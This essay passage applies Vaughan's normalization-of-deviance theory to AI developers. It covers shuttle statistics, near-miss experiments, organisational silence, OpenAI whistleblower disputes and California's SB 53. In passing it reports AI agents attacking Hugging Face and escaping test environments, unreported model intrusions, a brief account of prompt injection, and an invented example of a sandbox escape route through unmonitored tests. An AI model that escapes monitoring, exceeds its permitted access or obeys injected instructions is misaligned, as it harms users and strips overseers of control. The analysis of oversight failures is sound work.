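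Before the board reported, many people at NASA had believed that the Challenger and Columbia accidents had nothing in common. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes a NASA lunch after the report came out, at which a woman burst into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

### What 24 safe flights can show

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and the 1986 commission noted that this record had strengthened confidence in it. The record was much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

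(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 12% per flight, meaning that 24 safe flights could not rule out a true rate almost that high. A lower but still alarming rate would have produced the same record quite often.

| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 4% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% |

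If the shuttle's true loss rate had averaged one in every 25 flights, there would still have been better than a one-in-three chance of no losses up to that point. To bring the upper bound on the loss rate down to 1%, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss.

NASA's engineers had evidence beyond the flight record, including tests and engineering analysis. But the calculation also favours them, because it assumes that all flights were alike. *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and safe flights in mild weather reveal little about a seal that stiffens in the cold. Counting every returning shuttle as a success also discards information, because an eroded ring shows that the joint isn't working as intended, even if the crew is unharmed.

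Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such narrow escapes. They describe the experiment in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), written with Peter Madsen. Participants read about a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who, pressed for time, skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. The rest read that the spacecraft was lost. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the clean success, although the manager had made the same decision in both cases.

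In another experiment, participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a likely sandstorm with a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of this difference could be reasonable, because a person who doubts the 40% figure may count past survival as evidence against it. At a 40% risk per storm, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time. But the gap between 13% and three quarters is very large for such limited evidence. Participants were making choices about imaginary machines, with no engineering team and no career at stake, so the percentages can't be carried over to NASA. The experiments still show that a history of lucky escapes can make people bolder, even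 without a deadline or an overbearing manager.

### The argument applied to AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are prone to the process Vaughan described. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and look for each at AI companies. They believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's work to frontier AI.

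| Mechanism | Disaster used to illustrate it | Claimed counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*, after repeated slips in the launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*, after a run of flights that survived O-ring erosion | A model that passes its tests and causes no visible disaster seems to confirm that both the model and the tests are sound |
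| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island, where information about anomalies did not reach the people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may never reach or influence decisions about releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX, where the manufacturer's staff did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations |

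In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open. The operators received contradictory readings and misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Barkett and colleagues emphasise the years before the accident, when staff handled minor faults with informal workarounds that gradually became standard practice. Perrow used the same accident as an example of disasters that very complex, tightly linked systems will eventually produce however people behave. Barkett and colleagues call their reading complementary to his, which is fair, but the accident does little to confirm either theory because it fits both so well.

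Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which they say found consistent evidence of these dynamics in all five industries. This makes it unlikely that NASA was a special case. But the review examined how researchers had applied the concept of normalization of deviance, and they tend to apply a concept where they expect it to fit. The review is therefore better evidence that the process can occur in many industries than of how common it is in any of them.

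The evidence from AI companies is thinner. Competition is intense. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident, as well as safety researchers who resigned publicly and complained that their employers put products first. This suggests that the conditions for normalization exist, but it doesn't show that anyone has relaxed a limit. To match the O-ring files, a researcher would need records of similar anomalies over several months or years, the decisions to accept them, and the reasons people gave.

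Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 are poor examples of normalization because the developers had not noticed them. Anthropic, for instance, could not have accepted Claude's intrusions as normal in April because nobody there knew about them. Google's case is a little closer, since the company saw no need to disclose it on the grounds that Gemini had done no damage. Dillon and Tinsley's participants also reasoned from a harmless outcome. But Google was judging a single set of events rather than a long series, and it could decide not to publish them without deciding that they were safe.

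The number of anomalies, which reportedly reached tens of thousands by September, may be a greater danger. A team that sees the same kind of misbehaviour every day could easily come to regard it as normal for models, which is how O-ring erosion became routine at NASA.

### Tolerated security flaws and misleading test scores

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument, and one easier to check, about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them. An assistant that can read a user's email and send messages might be tricked into forwarding private documents to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger as saying that companies increasingly let untrusted model output trigger consequential actions, and that because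 this usually goes well, they relax their precautions or stop having a person check, on the grounds that "it worked last time".

This is close to Vaughan's theory because it involves a recognised flaw and a familiar security principle, that a system shouldn't act on instructions from strangers. A researcher could record which actions a product lets its model take without approval and see whether the list grows while the flaw remains. Rehberger's essay describes a plausible drift but doesn't measure it.

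His argument also shows why past survival is even weaker evidence in security than in spaceflight. The shuttle calculation assumed the same risk on every flight, but the risk of an attack depends partly on whether anyone is trying, and it can jump when a product becomes popular or someone publishes a working method. A year without a successful attack may mean that the defences are good or that nobody with the necessary skill was interested. Willison worries that nobody will care about the problem without a widely reported case of real economic harm.

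In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that test scores can be another source of false assurance. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model performs on a test. They argue that such scores describe a component, while safety depends on the whole system in which people use it. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers specified.

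One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure had introduced it. A high score for predicting costs would have made the system look better without making it fairer.

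Test scores could play the same part at an AI developer as the accepted amount of erosion did at NASA. Once a team has agreed that a certain score is good enough, it may focus on whether the next model reaches that score and stop asking whether the test still covers the ways the model could cause harm. Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations may carry out risk management for its own sake, long after it has stopped reducing risk. They describe the dangers behind most such disasters as well known beforehand but not acted on, whereas Vaughan found that people at NASA knew about the damage and sincerely believed it was not dangerous.

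### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators studied *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because they had gone wrong, which weakens any argument from these cases. Suppose 200 organisations let their safety limits drift and four of them suffer a disaster. Anyone who studies only those four will find drift every time and may conclude that drift leads to disaster, although 98% of the drifting organisations had no disaster.

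Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They say they chose the cases for their unusually full records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work rather than how often they end in failure. Such records hardly exist for organisations that have had no disaster, because only a disaster prompts anyone to collect them. The lack of a comparison with those organisations is still a weakness, even though the missing records explain it.

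Vaughan (2024) describes her later book on air traffic control as her "negative case", an account of how that system gets it mostly right. The book can help show what healthy organisations do differently, but it leaves out the most informative comparison, with organisations whose limits drifted far without a disaster following.

NASA's own files show that engineers used the "acceptable risk" procedure for parts throughout the shuttle. Every mission had many anomalies, but only O-ring erosion and foam strikes led to the loss of a crew. The procedure could also lead NASA to stop and make repairs, as it did for a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. So most accepted anomalies didn't end in disaster, and people at the time had no easy way to pick out the ones that would. Finding the same kind of drift at an AI developer would be a good reason to re-examine the accepted risks, but it wouldn't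 by itself show that a disaster was likely.

### Deviance without a settled norm

People can only normalise a deviation if there was a norm to deviate from. NASA's engineers had expectations about how the shuttle's booster joints should perform, and they could measure how much an O-ring had eroded. AI developers often have neither a mature standard nor a precise measurement. When a model behaves strangely, they may be unable to tell whether the behaviour is a dangerous anomaly or an ordinary quirk.

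Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with physical engineering imperfect, but they argue that it makes matters worse, because when there is no other standard, whatever companies do becomes the standard. That worry is reasonable, but this is a different problem. An industry that never had adequate limits may be just as dangerous as one that has relaxed them, but it needs to write some, whereas NASA needed to understand why it kept revising its own.

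Some differences also favour the developers. Many employ substantial safety teams, and researchers have discussed these risks openly for years, which was much less true of NASA or the nuclear industry before their disasters. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness isn't enough if the pressures and reporting lines stay the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The *Columbia* accident lends them some support, since foam struck the shuttle's wing seven years after Vaughan's book on *Challenger* was published.

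The evidence is consistent with the normalisation of deviance but doesn't prove it. A developer that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards, or it may have learned that the old version was unworkable. Comparing many revisions over time with what was happening when the company made them could help distinguish these explanations. If developers are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the language should become more permissive. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a rival's new model can bring new safety information and commercial pressure in the same week.

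Developers' own rules offer a more direct test for particular practices. A company that forbids its test models to access the internet has set a norm, even if the industry has none. If a model reaches it anyway, the company can block the route or amend the rule to allow this kind of access. One amendment might be sensible. But the company would be repeating NASA's decisions about the O-rings if it amended the rule after each breach, mainly because the last one had done no harm.

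## How staff stop raising concerns and managers stop hearing them

Somebody can notice an event, recognise it as abnormal and still change nothing, because the information never reaches anyone who can act on it. In the care home, the colleague who mentioned the double dose only over tea was afraid of having to defend herself. Even without that fear, she might have kept quiet if the manager had closed her last three forms within the day and she saw no point in filing a fourth. Or she might have told the shift leader, who then wrote only "some old stock in trolley" in the handover notes, leaving the manager unaware of the double dose.

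A manager may have no incident on file because workers fear punishment, because they believe nobody acts on reports, or because the message lost its meaning on the way up. These causes need different remedies. An anonymous form might help workers who fear punishment, but it does nothing about the other two causes. Companies often answer complaints about silence by saying that they have reporting channels, which mostly addresses fear.

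### Silence as a shared belief

*Organizational Silence*, a 2000 paper by the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, describes how staff withhold concerns when they share a belief that raising them is useless or dangerous. A new employee can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever having been punished or ignored.

Morrison and Milliken trace the belief largely to managers. Some managers dislike hearing bad news about their own decisions. They may also assume that employees mainly look after themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and give staff few ways to pass criticism up to them. Staff then say less, and managers take the quiet as a sign that things are going well. This can continue for years without anyone intending it, much like the unintentionally closed cultures in care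 homes.

That paper presented a theory without data. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, which Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published in 2003, drew on interviews with 40 employees. 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. People could give several reasons, and some cited both fear and futility.

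The study is small, and its 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost anyone with a long career can remember holding back at least once. It also can't show that people within any particular organisation shared a belief. But it does suggest that a company with a clean record on retaliation can still have many staff who stay silent, since many people worry more about their reputation with a boss than about dismissal.

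### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a study of medication errors at two American teaching hospitals. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. Staff in eight units answered a survey about leadership and teamwork, and over six months trained investigators recorded errors they found in patients' charts or heard about from staff.

Recorded errors ranged from about 2 to about 24 per 1,000 patient-days across the units. Units whose staff rated their nurse managers' coaching more highly tended to have more recorded errors, with a correlation of about 0.74, which at face value suggests that better management was worse for patients.

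Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were just more willing to talk about their errors. A research assistant who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by how openly people discussed mistakes closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in the open units thought it natural to tell the manager about a mistake, whereas those elsewhere spoke of blame. Edmondson published the results in 1996 as *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

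The arithmetic behind her explanation is simple:

recorded errors = actual errors × share of errors that somebody records

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient-days and records 80% of them, while another makes 40 and records 10%. The first has 16 on file and the second has 4, so the more dangerous unit looks four times safer. A new manager at the second unit then reduces its errors to 30 and persuades staff to record half of them. Its count rises from 4 to 15, and a director who looks only at the count will think the manager has made things worse.

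With only eight units, the correlation of 0.74 is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson also had no measure of the true number of errors, so sicker patients or more complicated drugs could explain some of the difference. The assistant's independent ranking makes openness the more convincing explanation, but a high count isn't necessarily good news. To interpret any count, we need a separate estimate of how many events occurred, like the one the US inspector general's reviewers made when they found that hospitals had missed half the harm.

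Edmondson later developed the idea of *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that members will not be punished for admitting errors or asking questions. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she measured it by asking members questions such as whether colleagues held mistakes against each other. Teams that scored higher were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and talk about errors.

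Psychological safety describes a team, whereas organisational silence can affect a whole company. Members of a research group at an AI developer might discuss their worries freely with each other but all believe that telling the executives is a waste of time.

### How a warning loses its meaning on the way up

*Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. Her main example at NASA was the review before each shuttle launch, which began with the contractors and moved up through four levels to headquarters, with presentations becoming shorter at each level. The people at the top had to cover the whole shuttle, so they relied on specialists below them to decide what mattered. Once those specialists had classed O-ring erosion as an acceptable risk, senior officials saw at most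 a brief entry about a known issue.

The top officials responsible for launching *Challenger* never heard that the contractor's engineers had objected in a teleconference the night before. The managers on the call considered the objection resolved, and Vaughan argues that NASA's rules did not require them to pass it on.

The same thing could happen at an AI developer. In an invented example, an engineer writes three pages explaining that 6 of 40 test environments have no alert for outside network traffic and describing a route an agent could use to get out. Her team leader, who has a dozen such notes to summarise, writes, "Monitoring gaps in some environments, fix planned." The department's weekly report marks the item amber because a plan exists. The executive who decides whether testing continues gets a page with 30 items, 25 of them green. The engineer has raised her concern and her colleagues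 have reported honestly, but the executive has not been told that there is a way out of the sandbox.

Reports from outside can stall in the same way. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, told the *New York Times* that his team had reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official reporting programme. In the version of the article that DT Next published, he says the report languished until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, who all responded well. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Informal contact worked better than the official programme, even though nobody seems to have been afraid or hostile.

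### OpenAI's exit agreements and other disclosures in 2024

Public complaints about silence at AI developers became common in 2024, and most were about OpenAI. The best evidence from that year is a set of company papers that the journalist Kelsey Piper published in *Vox* in May. They showed that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from the promise.

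Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had already left, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. Few employees could afford to do that. Agreements that tie equity to not criticising the company silence former employees, who would otherwise be among the freest to speak. Current staff then hear less about why their colleagues left.

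In July, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, asking it to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements had illegally restricted staff from speaking about risks. According to AP, the letter was written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. The letter was an allegation, and is weaker evidence than the exit papers.

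The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had both named and anonymous signatories. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) counts more than a dozen, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The group asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but the demand was much broader. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes it as protection for raising concerns both internally and with the public.

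Another disclosure concerned a bypassed safety check. In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had approved the model. The board had not been asked about the test, so it could not object. In a letter to Altman, the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft first denied testing the model without approval, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee brought it to public attention. Microsoft's admission is good evidence because it contradicts the company's own earlier denial.

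Two further accounts concern whether OpenAI's leaders listened to staff. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on aligning models with human intentions, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities (Fortune, 2024). In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date despite employees' concerns. A spokesperson responded that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners" (Press Herald, 2024).

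Leike spoke up, as did the employees who had objected to the schedule. They complained that speaking up had little effect, which over time can teach others not to bother. Kokotajlo later estimated that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he describes them as people "individually giving up". That is his interpretation of their motives, but it is what we would expect if they had come to see raising concerns as futile.

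### Warnings that reached executives in 2026

The clearest allegation that managers ignored warnings comes from a *New York Times* report of 29 September 2026, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. A longer version in DT Next adds that, according to the workers, OpenAI introduced no further security measures.

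The reporters saw messages containing the warnings, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on memory, although the paper did not publish the messages in full. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it is anonymous testimony. Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

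A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for safety issues, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His reply, as the newspaper reported it, did not address the two employees' emails. It also doesn't answer the main charge, because the employees had found a way to reach the executives and so did not lack a channel.

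Hindsight may make the warnings look more decisive than they were. Staff at a large company probably send executives many warnings, and after an accident reporters will look for the ones that came true. To judge the executives fairly, we would need to know how specific these emails were and how often similar warnings had led to action. But inadequate monitoring during tests is quite close to what went wrong in July, and the reported answer was about the schedule. A reply that the executives had checked the monitoring and found it adequate would have been a judgement about safety, even if a mistaken one.

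In late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised the warnings in a letter to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August. The lawmakers relied on the *New York Times* for the warnings, so their letter does not independently confirm them.

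A Reuters report in November was partly independent, although its sources were also anonymous and could overlap with earlier ones. According to Mediafax's summary, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), five people told Reuters that employees had taken security worries to executives and the board. The worries included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* dates the first warnings to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and reports that some staff concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems and regularly reviewed its internal tools. The warnings were mostly about theft and spying, so they are better evidence of how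 the company handled bad news than of how it tested models.

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its main safety policy, criticised the company's culture under his own name in *The Atlantic* after leaving. People Matters quotes him as saying that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and failing to take the care he believed was needed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the pace the company was moving.

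That sounds more like a sense of futility than fear. Robinson mainly criticised a general way of working, and that criticism is harder to check than a claim that a named executive rejected a particular warning. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. OpenAI had done both by then, though after the July attack.

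On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, they had nothing to report, but if managers ignored a report, the failure came later and was more culpable. No court has tested the allegations. Pusateri replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

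### Three dismissals and what colleagues may learn from them

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the time the *New York Times* report appeared. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the investigation too. Wang had helped start a campaign to slow, or "pace", AI development.

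The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

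OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak says the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job, and that he believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she had asked the company to remove it. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

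OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They say that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They also say that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

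Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't reveal without exposing trade secrets or its former employees' private affairs, and any company would investigate a leak about its model designs. But outsiders can't check an accusation that lacks details, and the researchers can't fully answer it.

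Whether the remaining staff at OpenAI keep quiet depends less on the true reason for the three dismissals than on what they believe it was. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, warns that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Someone who doesn't know where the line is will probably avoid some permitted conversations too. That could happen even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals.

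Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is plausible but weak evidence, because it is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and the colleagues are, by his account, too frightened to confirm it. A clear written rule would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals. Under a deal that lets METR staff work inside Anthropic, the company has told its employees to share information with them except for certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee there can at least look up whether a topic is allowed.

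### Open dissent at the same companies

There is also good evidence that staff at AI developers do speak up. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. In a later post, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang gave the total as 1,386 and guessed that this was about 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. It is hard to imagine hundreds of NASA engineers publicly asking the government to slow the shuttle programme before the *Challenger* disaster.

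The researchers' own history also suggests that OpenAI used to allow open disagreement. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In an internal channel that included the chief scientist, Balesni also shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and he says he discussed a similar one with a board member and a senior executive. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that until their dismissal they could disagree openly and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on outside expertise. They have little reason to exaggerate how open the company used to be, since they now accuse it of silencing them.

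Concerns did sometimes change decisions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to the same *New York Times* report that described the two ignored warnings. But the cancellation came two months after a very public attack, when executives had much more reason to listen than they had in the spring.

Signing a petition also differs from reporting a fault. A signatory joins hundreds of colleagues in a general opinion about the industry, and by September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the idea of pacing. An engineer who reports that a particular team left a test unmonitored is usually alone and is criticising someone they work with. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees worried about the consequences of doing this. A company could therefore employ many outspoken critics of AI in general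 and still receive few reports about specific tests.

Most of the available testimony concerns OpenAI. Anthropic has also had public departures, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which is too vague to show that anyone ignored a particular concern. OpenAI may well have a worse culture than its competitors, but it may also have more people willing to talk, as Edmondson's open units did. If a developer's staff never complain in public, its culture could be healthier or they could be more afraid to speak.

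Neither the petition nor the testimony shows how many employees have kept a concern to themselves. An anonymous survey at several developers, using questions like Edmondson's, would be much better evidence if most staff answered and employers never saw individual replies. Asking about each person's last concern and what became of it would also help, because a general question about feeling safe would miss people who feel safe but have given up on raising concerns.

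### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected people who report lawbreaking. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that this left them exposed, because many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. For example, a poorly monitored test may be reckless without breaking any rule.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against some employees for reporting dangers, or to use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. These protections apply only to reports about certain dangers made to certain recipients. The law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state.

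| | Protected | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Person reporting | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Other employees, contractors and outside advisers |
| Recipient | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Journalists, the public and outside groups such as METR |
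| Subject | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Smaller dangers and careless practices that break no rule |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists, and doesn't have to be right. But someone who writes that tests lack monitoring might struggle to show they had a danger of that size in mind.

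Covered employees may have an easier route under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises monitoring during tests and a team leaves it out, that may break the law, and a covered employee can report it however small the immediate danger. Staff protection therefore depends partly on how the company words its own policy. Precise promises give employees more to report than vague ones, so developers have an awkward incentive to be vague.

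The dismissals at OpenAI show which disclosures might be protected. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not obviously qualify, because outside safety groups are not on the list of recipients. Warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor agents might qualify, if the researcher reasonably believed that this loss created a catastrophic risk. An employee who sued would have to show that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, so it could no longer rely on undisclosed reasons.

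Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any role who report a suspected breach of law to the government or a manager. Federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but those reports must concern securities law. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report security flaws or serious dangers in AI. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers both employees and contractors, and in some circumstances protects them if they go public. For AI, it applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act rather than to bad practice in general.

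SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, to give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response, and to share the reports with directors and senior officers at least quarterly. Anonymity should reduce fear, and regular updates should reduce the sense that reporting is futile if they contain real news. Sending reports straight to directors avoids some of the layers in which a warning can lose its meaning. But a director with 40 reports to read at once will want a summary, and a warning could lose its meaning again when someone lower in the company writes it.

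## How alerts and reports are closed without a full investigation

A report can reach someone with the authority to act and still change very little. In the care home, the manager closed the double-dose case within a day but left the old box of tablets in the trolley, where another worker could pick it up a week later.

People inside an organisation can easily miss this failure because everyone involved has done something sensible. The colleague filed a report, the manager responded, and the home recorded the incident as closed. To find the cause, the manager would have had to keep working after the immediate problem had gone away, with other jobs waiting and nobody complaining.

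### Nurses who worked around problems

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied how hospital nurses respond to failures in their work. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), they observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. About 14% were errors, in which somebody did a task wrongly or did an unnecessary one. The rest were problems, meaning that something a nurse needed, such as equipment or information, was missing or wrong.

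Tucker and Edmondson divided the nurses' responses to problems into two kinds. In first-order problem solving, the nurse gets what the patient needs and carries on. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also does something about the cause. Even telling the person responsible counted as second-order, but the nurses' responses to only about 7% of the problems qualified.

Suppose a nurse runs out of clean linen and takes some from another unit. Her patient has a clean bed within minutes, but the laundry staff don't find out that they sent too little, and the other unit may now run short. Tucker and Edmondson trace this kind of workaround to three things hospitals normally value: nurses took personal responsibility for coping, their units ran with little spare time, and managers left competent staff to get on with the job.

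The nurses' choices also made sense individually. In an invented example, a workaround takes 5 minutes, a lasting fix would take one nurse 2 hours, and each of the 20 nurses on a unit runs into the problem once a fortnight. The fix takes as long as 24 workarounds, so the nurse who makes it would need 48 weeks to save that much of her own time. The unit as a whole would save that much in less than three weeks, because its nurses run into the problem ten times a week. Unless someone is responsible for the time the whole unit loses, the nurses will probably keep using the workaround.

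This differs from organisational silence, because a nurse may be willing to speak up but never get round to it. The study was small, and an observer who leaves at the end of a shift would miss a complaint the nurse made at the following week's meeting, so the 7% figure may be somewhat too low. The conclusion would change only if the figure were far too low.

### Collecting more reports than anyone can investigate

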